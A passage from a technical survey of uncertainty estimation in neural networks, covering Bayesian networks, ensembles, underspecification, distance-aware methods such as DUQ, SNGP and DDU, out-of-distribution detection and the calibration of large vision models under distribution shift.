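Kendall and Gal concluded that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images and aleatoric uncertainty does not. The table supports the claim about epistemic uncertainty for both tasks, but the claim about aleatoric uncertainty only for distances. For labels, the aleatoric score also rose on unfamiliar images, more than doubling on indoor scenes.

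The uncertainty scores are also hard to use for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The distance network trained on all the data had a variance of 4.87 on unfamiliar indoor scenes, while the one trained on a quarter of the data had a higher variance, 7.73, on familiar scenes. A threshold chosen for one network would therefore have to be reset for the other. The table doesn't report how large the errors were on the indoor scenes, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty was high enough.

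### Why nothing guarantees it

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a thought experiment in which uncertainty is low on inputs unlike the training data, even with exact Bayesian inference. Suppose a learner considers only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Data from a small region are enough to rule out h, so the learner has no uncertainty left anywhere, including in regions with no data.

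Neural networks can represent many functions, but it still matters which ones the prior favors. D'Angelo and Henning study this with Gaussian processes, which directly specify how strongly a function's values at any two inputs are correlated. A Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process when its layers are infinitely wide, which makes exact inference possible.

In the most convenient case, the correlation depends only on the distance r between the inputs, as exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a fixed length. After one noiseless observation, the variance at distance r is

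1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)

Uncertainty is zero at the observed point, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. It approaches its starting value far from the data, which is the desired behavior.

In infinitely wide ReLU networks, by contrast, the variance before training grows with the size of the input instead of staying constant. Without bias terms, doubling the brightness of an image doubles the output of every network, and so quadruples the variance. A very dark image would have almost no uncertainty, however unusual its content. D'Angelo and Henning found similar uncertainty in networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on small problems. They also found that two priors over the weights could fit the same data well but give very different uncertainty elsewhere.

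They also argue that good generalization can conflict with high uncertainty far from the data. They fitted a repeating signal with the distance-based prior and with one that assumes the signal repeats. The repeating prior had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range because inputs one period apart count as the same input.

Whether this confidence is a fault depends on what the uncertainty estimate is used for. If the signal does keep repeating outside the training range, the prediction is correct and the confidence is justified. Disagreement measures uncertainty about the output, which can be low even when the input is unusual. The risk is that the confidence would be just as high if the signal stopped repeating there.

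### Many solutions, equally good in testing

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on data like the training data. These models may behave quite differently on other inputs.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 1.2 and D = 1 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at 1.5% with the first pair of values and 48% with the second.

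D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D. The range of forecasts depended on the distribution they drew the starting values from. If every member of an ensemble started from D = 1, they would all forecast a small epidemic without any evidence for it.

They found the same problem in large networks when they trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation across networks of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict how well it would do on pixelated ones.

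Language models also vary in ways that ordinary tests miss. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the 340-million-parameter model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 fine-tuned models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated occupations with women and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models.

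In these cases the networks' predictions do differ, so an ensemble would reveal some of the uncertainty. But D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative, because changing the random seed produces only some of the models that fit equally well.

### Ensembles under increasing corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the standard comparison of methods on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. They measured calibration mainly by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A result of 0.10 means confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

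These are the median and the upper quartile of that gap over all the corrupted test sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

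Temperature scaling adjusts a network's overall confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data. It works well when inputs are mildly corrupted, but the correction is wrong once accuracy falls. Every method got worse as corruption increased. Ensembles had the smallest errors under strong corruption, and five members gave most of the benefit.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles do better only because they contain more weights. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. This evidence is useful, but the models were not matched in size, since the wider network had roughly four times as many weights as the original and the ensemble had ten times as many.

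Results were worse on inputs from outside the training classes. Most methods trained on handwritten digits made confident predictions on letters. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a mix of DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria in the training data and 60 classes that were not. Even with the best method, an ensemble, predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

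### A better posterior, worse predictions

If ensembles work because they approximate Bayesian inference, a more accurate approximation should work better still. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested this with their expensive Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and the average over all corruptions and intensities:

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
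|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Cheaper sampler using small batches | 89.3% | 78.8% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo lost its advantage over a single network on corrupted images. On the most strongly pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for an ordinarily trained network.

Although it classified damaged images poorly, it was slightly better than the ensemble at recognizing unfamiliar ones. The probability that it was less confident about a random image of a house number than about a random CIFAR-10 image was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the ensemble.

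### A pixel that is always black

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced much of this failure to weights that the training data don't determine. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every image. Their value is always zero, so the first-layer weights that multiply them have no effect on the training loss.

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior for that weight is therefore the same as its prior, no matter how many digits the training set contains. Ordinary training with weight decay instead brings the weight close to zero, because the data don't affect it and the penalty shrinks it a little at every step.

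Suppose noise makes the corner pixels nonzero at test time. They have almost no effect on the ordinary network, because its weights on them are about zero, but each Bayesian sample multiplies them by random weights. With 100 such pixels, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.3, the disturbance to each hidden unit has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

These disturbances shift the average prediction as well as spreading out the samples, because ReLU keeps only the positive ones. A unit whose input should be zero therefore has an average output of about 0.6 instead of zero. In a linear model, the disturbances would cancel when averaged over many samples, since they are as often negative as positive.

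The same argument applies to any linear relation that holds throughout the training set. For example, if two neighboring pixels are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. For convolutional layers, the relation must hold within every small patch of the image.

To test this, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits along directions in which the training images hardly vary. The Bayesian network's accuracy fell sharply, but the ordinary network's did not. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the directions of greatest variation.

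The explanation fits the results on noisy images better than those on blurred ones. The Bayesian ResNet also did badly on blurred images, even though blurring makes neighboring pixels more alike and so should mostly preserve such relations. Similar relations among units deeper in the network may be responsible, since weights attached to a unit that is always off are also undetermined.

Ensembles avoid this problem because weight decay drives weights that the training data don't determine toward zero in every member. This is right when the corner of an image contains only random noise. But if a mark in the corner did matter, all the members would ignore it, and their agreement would hide the error. The Bayesian samples would disagree, which fairly reflects the evidence. Their weakness is the prior, under which a pixel that never varied in training is as likely to matter as any other.

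### Proposed fixes

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues change that prior. For the first layer, they replace the usual Gaussian with one whose covariance is

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. Weights along directions in which the inputs vary keep a wide prior, and those along constant directions have a variance of only ε.

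With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with ensembles in two of the settings tested, a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The prior did little for a convolutional network on MNIST, which needed a further prior limiting the sum of the weights. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network still did worse than a single ordinary network.

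Making the posterior much narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes helped with some kinds of noise but hurt with other corruptions. It gave no significant gain on average over the MNIST corruptions.

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, learn a single setting of the weights instead of a distribution over them, and multiply the signals of each hidden unit by random numbers. Training with this noise resembles training on corrupted images, and the training objective also rewards variation in the random numbers. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a network with more varied random numbers had a lower loss on clean images and at every level of corruption. The method makes predictions more stable on damaged images, but this doesn't imply that its uncertainty will be higher on new kinds of object.

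### More data and larger networks

Regression suggests that the effect of more data depends on how an input is unfamiliar. Take the linear model with noise, prior and inputs all of unit size, and add a feature that is always zero in training. The epistemic variances are:

| Training examples | Typical input (x = 1) | Extreme input (x = 3) | New feature (value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.089 | 1 |
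| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 1 |

As the training data grows, the variance for an extreme value of a known feature falls but stays nine times the variance for a typical value. Uncertainty about a feature absent from the training data never falls, so the gap between it and uncertainty about known features keeps widening.

In Kendall and Gal's experiments, more training data lowered epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs for one network but not for another. With four times the data, the distance network's epistemic variance on unfamiliar indoor scenes fell by two-thirds, about as much as on familiar scenes. The labelling network's variance on indoor scenes rose slightly, and its ratio of unfamiliar to familiar variance rose from 5.6 to 8.7. The comparison covers only one pair of training sizes for each task, so the difference between the tasks could have other causes.

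D'Amour and colleagues measured how often two networks chose different classes, both among the 50 ResNet-50s and among 30 copies of BiT, a larger ResNet pretrained on 300 million images. For unfamiliar images, they used ObjectNet, a set of images of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Networks | Disagreement on ImageNet, same classes | Disagreement on ObjectNet | Error on ObjectNet |
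|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.5% | 50.9% | 74.1% |
| BiT | 9.4% | 25.3% | 48.0% |

The larger networks disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the drop was proportionally larger on familiar images. The ratio of disagreement on unfamiliar images to disagreement on familiar ones therefore rose from 2.1 to 2.7.

However, disagreement on ObjectNet fell by half, while error fell by only about a third. When two networks choose different classes, at least one must be wrong, so their average error is at least half their disagreement rate. This lower bound is 25% for the ResNet-50s, about a third of their actual error, and 13% for BiT, about a quarter of its actual error.

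Some of this difference probably arises because all the BiT copies started from the same pretrained network and so shared any errors it had. BiT also differs from ResNet-50 in size and training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Results from other ensembles are mixed. In Kirsch's digit classifiers, the ratio of disagreement on unfamiliar inputs to disagreement on familiar ones also rose with width. But in some of Fellaji and Pennerath's CIFAR-10 ensembles the ratio was below 1, meaning that the members disagreed less on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

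## Can a single network tell that an input is far from its training data?

A single network can often detect that an input is far from its training data, provided its internal features still distinguish that input from familiar ones. Ordinary classifiers make little use of this information, and their confidence can even rise with distance. Several methods therefore use one network to measure distance directly. They don't depend on disagreement between networks, which shrinks in ensembles of wide networks. But a prediction can still be correct when the input is far from the training data.

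### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any ReLU classifier's confidence in one class approaches 100% as its input x is multiplied by a growing number α. The network's logits are linear functions of its input as long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, and the units eventually stop switching as α grows. From then on, each logit changes linearly with α, and logits with different slopes move apart without limit.

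The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. With two classes, the first has probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its logit minus the other. Suppose that far from the data the logits are 0.8α + 1 and 0.5α + 2, so that d = 0.3α − 1. The first class then has probability 0.88 at α = 10, 0.9997 at α = 30, and within 10⁻¹² of 1 at α = 100. Temperature scaling only delays this increase, since halving the logits means that α must be about twice as large for the same confidence.

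The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues also show that some networks avoid this behavior. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink exponentially with the squared distance to a training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so the network gives every class nearly the same probability.

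### A Bayesian last layer

Uncertainty about the weights can limit this confidence, because its effect on the logits also grows with the input. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that for two classes it is enough to put a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights. With φ for the last hidden layer's outputs, and m and S for the mean and covariance of the weights, the logit is approximately

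z = mᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀSφ)

As φ grows, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so z approaches a constant. With a single weight of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the limit is 1.60, so confidence never exceeds 0.83.

This limit gets weaker as the posterior narrows. If the weight's variance falls as 1/n, 100 times as much data reduces its standard deviation to 0.1, and confidence can exceed 0.999999. The theorem guarantees that confidence stays below 1, but not that it is low.

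Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on ten-class problems, using random noise multiplied by 2,000 as input. For a CIFAR-10 network, the method reduced average confidence on the noise from 98.7% to 17.4%. For an MNIST network, confidence stayed at 99.9%, although a Gaussian over all the layers reduced it to 56%. The tests also favored the method, because the researchers chose the width of the prior partly by how uncertain it made the network on random noise.

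*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose probability outweighs that of all the original classes on inputs far from the training data.

### Feature collapse

Neither repair helps if the hidden layers map unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones, because no later layer can then separate them. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse.

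In their example, each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, both usually within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, so the best classifier ignores x₂ and treats the input (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0). The network should flag an x₂ of 1000 if x₂ is a medical measurement, but it is right to ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which changes in the input the features should preserve.

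Ordinary output layers are a separate problem, because their confidence depends on an input's distance from the boundary between classes rather than its distance from the data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the two-moons toy dataset, where correcting only the features or only the output layer still left the network confident in regions without data.

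### Features that preserve distance

The usual remedy for feature collapse is to limit how much the feature map h can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same features, and the upper bound prevents small changes in the input from changing the features too much.

van Amersfoort and colleagues approximate this with a gradient penalty. During training, they penalize the network when the slope of its summed class scores differs from 1. They admit that they can't fully explain why this works. The penalty affects only the direction in which this sum changes fastest, and a small color photograph has 3,072 input dimensions, so the features could still collapse in the others.

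*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) uses residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that *h(x)* = *x* + *g(x)*. If *g* multiplies distances by at most *a*, where *a* < 1, the whole block multiplies them by at least 1 − *a* and at most 1 + *a*. Spectral normalization keeps *a* small by rescaling each weight matrix whenever its largest stretching factor exceeds a chosen limit.

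For a deep network, the guarantee is very loose. With a = 0.5 and twelve blocks, two inputs at a distance of 1 could have features anywhere from 0.0002 to 130 apart. The bounds also apply to distance between pixel values, which often has little to do with meaning. For example, shifting a striped image slightly can change nearly every pixel without changing what the image shows.

### DUQ: distance to class centers

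Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method from van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax with distances to class centers:

1. The network computes features for the input, and a separate matrix for each class transforms them.
2. The score for each class is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d² is the mean squared difference between the transformed features and the class center, and σ sets the scale.
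3. Training pushes the score toward 1 for the correct class and toward 0 for the others. Each center is a moving average of its class's transformed features.
4. The highest score determines the prediction, and a low highest score signals uncertainty.

With σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.1 from a class center gives a score of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores don't have to sum to 1, so an input can score near zero for every class. But an ambiguous input of a familiar kind may also be far from every center. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimation, treats DUQ's score as total uncertainty.

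A CIFAR-10 network with DUQ scored 0.927 at detecting images of house numbers on the usual measure, where guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary network scored 0.906, and an ensemble of five scored 0.933. Without the gradient penalty, DUQ scored only 0.861, but the penalty reduced its classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

DUQ was hard to train on datasets with more classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the gradient penalty.

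### SNGP: a Gaussian-process output layer

Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines spectral normalization with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. The output layer applies about a thousand random cosine functions to the features h(x), producing a vector Φ(x), and learns one weight per entry for each class. The inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) is close to 1 if h(x) and h(x′) are similar, and close to 0 if they are far apart.

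The weights start with variance 1, and each training example i adds to their precision:

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Φᵢ Φᵢᵀ

Σ on the left is the covariance of one class's weights, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to that class. The variance of the logit at a new input x is Φ(x)ᵀ Σ Φ(x). As in Bayesian regression, it shrinks where there is more training data.

For example, suppose all the training examples have identical features and pᵢ = 0.5. The logit variance at different distances from them, measured in feature space, is:

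| Training examples | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.646 | 0.9999 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.632 | 0.9999 |

More data removes the uncertainty at distance 0 but hardly changes it at distance 3, as users want. If features collapse, however, an unfamiliar input can end up at distance 0, and more data then makes the network more certain about it too. SNGP therefore also needs features that preserve distance.

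SNGP predicts by averaging the softmax over the distribution of logits, so a large variance makes the probabilities more even. Liu and colleagues argue that if the true label of an unfamiliar input could be anything, equal probabilities minimize the largest possible expected loss. Equal probabilities may be too cautious for an unfamiliar input that resembles a known class, such as a pickup truck shown to a network trained on trucks.

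In tests on CIFAR-10, SNGP was better than an ensemble of ten networks at detecting both house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs, and took about a sixth of the time per image. On corrupted images, its calibration error was 0.090, close to the ensemble's 0.087 and well below the ordinary network's 0.153. It was less accurate than the ensemble on these images (74.6% against 77.9%). Adding SNGP to the language model BERT, trained to recognize requests for 150 services, raised the chance of ranking an unrelated request as more uncertain than a valid one from 0.897 to 0.969.

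### DDU: a density fitted to the features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that a network doesn't need a special output layer if its features are good. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. It then passes the training set through the network once and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. A low total density at a new input indicates epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

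They compared the methods using the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DUQ and SNGP did no better than the ordinary network at detecting house numbers here, so their advantage in the original papers may have depended on how well the baseline was trained. DDU matched the ensemble. However, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of images from other classes, DDU scored only 0.594 and the ordinary network scored 0.507, which is about chance.

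DDU worked almost as well without spectral normalization. It did much worse with VGG-16, a network without residual connections, so Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that these connections matter more than spectral normalization. Residual connections alone don't provide the mathematical guarantee, so it is doubtful that the guarantee explains DDU's success.

When Mukhoti and colleagues increased the training data from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the average log density that DDU gave test images rose from −1,715 to −325. Disagreement in an ensemble of five networks fell from 0.457 to 0.048 nats, close to the 1/n rule. They interpret the rising density as a sign of falling epistemic uncertainty, but densities from different networks are hard to compare. For example, halving every feature in a network with 512 features raises the log density by 355 without changing what the network has learned.

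### Do the scores predict errors?

Most of these tests measure whether a method can recognize images from another dataset. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether the scores predict errors as the inputs gradually change. They used corrupted CIFAR photographs and Cityscapes street scenes, as well as scenes from the driving simulator CARLA with fading light and increasing rain. They call this property calibration, but they measured only ranking, meaning the chance that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one.

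| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

(DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100 and on the street scenes.)

DDU did worse than softmax entropy in every test, and slightly worse than guessing on CARLA. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-network method that consistently beats softmax entropy, although on CARLA it was marginally behind. They argue that SNGP does better because it bases uncertainty on its predictions. DDU's density depends only on the features, which also vary in ways unrelated to whether the prediction is correct.

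Mukhoti and colleagues had already partly answered this criticism. They argue that a model fitted to the density of features generally won't give well-calibrated class probabilities, so DDU keeps the softmax for ambiguous inputs. Postels and colleagues tested the density alone, which penalized DDU for errors on familiar but ambiguous images that the density isn't meant to detect. A test that combined both of DDU's scores would be fairer. But ambiguity alone probably doesn't explain the result on CARLA, where a useful measure of unfamiliarity should have helped as the light faded.

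The criticism still has support. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* repeats the warning that these methods are sensitive to architecture and training choices. The criticism also fits the finding by Paplhám and colleagues that how well a method detects unfamiliar images does little to predict how well it finds reducible error.

### Does large-scale pretraining prevent collapse?

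Pretraining on varied data could reduce feature collapse, because a network that has to distinguish thousands of classes can't discard as much information. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on CIFAR. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean. This distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary less.

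| Pretrained network | CIFAR-100 network detecting CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 network detecting CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet, 50 layers | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| BiT ResNet, 101 layers, three times as wide | 0.901 | 0.946 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 0.955 | 0.984 |

The best earlier result for a CIFAR-100 network detecting CIFAR-10 was about 0.85. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the larger ResNet did better in one direction and slightly worse in the other. The type of pretraining also mattered. A vision transformer pretrained without labels scored 0.888, compared with 0.931 for one pretrained with labels and fine-tuned to about the same accuracy.

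Fort and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the transformer's features, using only one example image from each unfamiliar class, and it reached a detection score of 0.987. No classifier could have separated the unfamiliar classes this well if their features had collapsed onto those of familiar classes. The features therefore already contained the information needed to tell them apart, and the distance score did not capture all of it.

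However, these images were unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning data. ImageNet-21k includes many kinds of animals and vehicles, so the networks had probably already learned to recognize most of the CIFAR-10 classes. The results show that distinctions learned in pretraining can survive fine-tuning, but they don't show that pretraining prevents collapse for kinds of input absent from both datasets. Pretraining wasn't enough by itself either, since in an example with cars as the unfamiliar class, distances separated the cars well only after fine-tuning.

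For text, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) likewise found that pretrained transformers detected unfamiliar inputs surprisingly well. That result predates today's large language models, which train on so much text that inputs they have certainly never seen are much harder to find.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests more recent pretrained satellite-image models on scenes with increasing cloud cover. Replacing the usual output layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted to clear images did not reduce calibration error, which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Ensembles of output layers helped somewhat but remained badly calibrated. A distance-based output layer can therefore still help on top of a large pretrained network, although none of the three methods fully restored calibration.

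## Are larger vision and image-text models better calibrated under distribution shift?

Within most families of image classifiers, larger networks are slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on images like those they were trained on, but better calibrated on shifted images. But architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning seem to matter more than size. A model with good average calibration can still make confident errors on a particular kind of image.

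### Expected calibration error

For image classifiers, researchers usually check calibration only for the top class, whose probability they call the model's confidence. The standard measure, which Ovadia and colleagues used for corrupted images, is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

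For example, suppose a classifier labels 100 images, which fall into two bins:

| Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The ECE depends on how the images are binned. With all 100 images in one bin, the average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.77, so the ECE is only 0.04, because underconfidence on some images cancels overconfidence on others. Very small bins inflate the ECE. A classifier that is 80% confident about every image and right about 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but with one image per bin, the gap is 0.2 for each correct answer and 0.8 for each wrong one, which gives an ECE of 0.32.

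### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that accurate new networks were worse calibrated than a small, older one. Among ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, deeper and wider networks made fewer mistakes but had much higher expected calibration error (ECE).

Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because a large network can classify nearly all its training images correctly. After that, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run, the loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Networks trained with less weight decay were also worse calibrated, but they don't claim to have shown what causes the poor calibration.

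Temperature scaling corrects miscalibration by dividing all the logits by one number T before the softmax. The value of T is the one that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled images. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 4, the confidence is 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.88 with T = 2. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

| Network | Dataset | ECE before | ECE after |
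|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 |

Giving each class its own scaling factor led to almost the same solution as using one factor for all classes. An even more flexible correction overfitted the held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.255. Most of the miscalibration was therefore general overconfidence, at least on test images like the held-out ones.

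### Newer architectures break the pattern

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and many shifted versions of it. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks from 2017. The best were vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions.

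On ordinary ImageNet images, larger models in most families still had slightly higher ECE than smaller ones after temperature scaling. On corrupted images, larger models had lower ECE in most families, most clearly when the corruption was severe. Calibration got worse as corruption increased, but more slowly in larger models.

More pretraining data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration. These are the ECEs on ordinary ImageNet images, after temperature scaling, for two sizes of BiT, the family of pretrained ResNets:

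| Pretraining images | 50 layers | 101 layers, three times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins of about 400 images each, and in a bin that size, a perfectly calibrated network with 80% confidence would show an average gap of 0.016 between confidence and accuracy by chance alone. They also found that ECE could rise or fall with a network's error rate depending on the number of bins. The ranking of families was more robust, since it was similar with log loss and the Brier score.

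Model size and pretraining did not explain the differences in calibration between families. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT networks, and making a BiT network larger or smaller did not close the gap. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture is responsible. But the families also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

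For users, these differences in calibration may matter less than accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks on a task where a network can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an expected calibration error 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had a lower overall penalty at every refusal rate up to 70%.

### Size and pretraining in Plex

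Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) at Google found clearer benefits from scale. In *Plex*, they tested vision transformers with 22 to 325 million parameters on calibration and many other measures of reliability. Average ECE fell with each increase in size. Models pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of up to 4 billion web images, were also consistently better calibrated than models pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

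The pretraining result differs from that of Minderer and colleagues, who used another architecture and measured the effect only on familiar images. JFT differs from ImageNet-21k in content as well as size, so the improvement may not come from the number of images.

Plex adds an efficient form of ensembling and a modified output layer to the pretrained network. These changes roughly halved the ECE on familiar images and lowered it by about 0.03 on shifted ones. Among the language models that Tran and colleagues tested, a medium-sized model with such changes was better calibrated on average than a large one without them.

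Tran and colleagues also tested whether a model's pretraining loss predicts its later performance on each kind of task. The loss predicted most results, including accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar classes, but it predicted calibration only weakly. A developer who lowers the loss by scaling up therefore can't count on better calibration.

### When shift makes calibration look better

Some newer classifiers are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, mostly because it was underconfident. An older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038.

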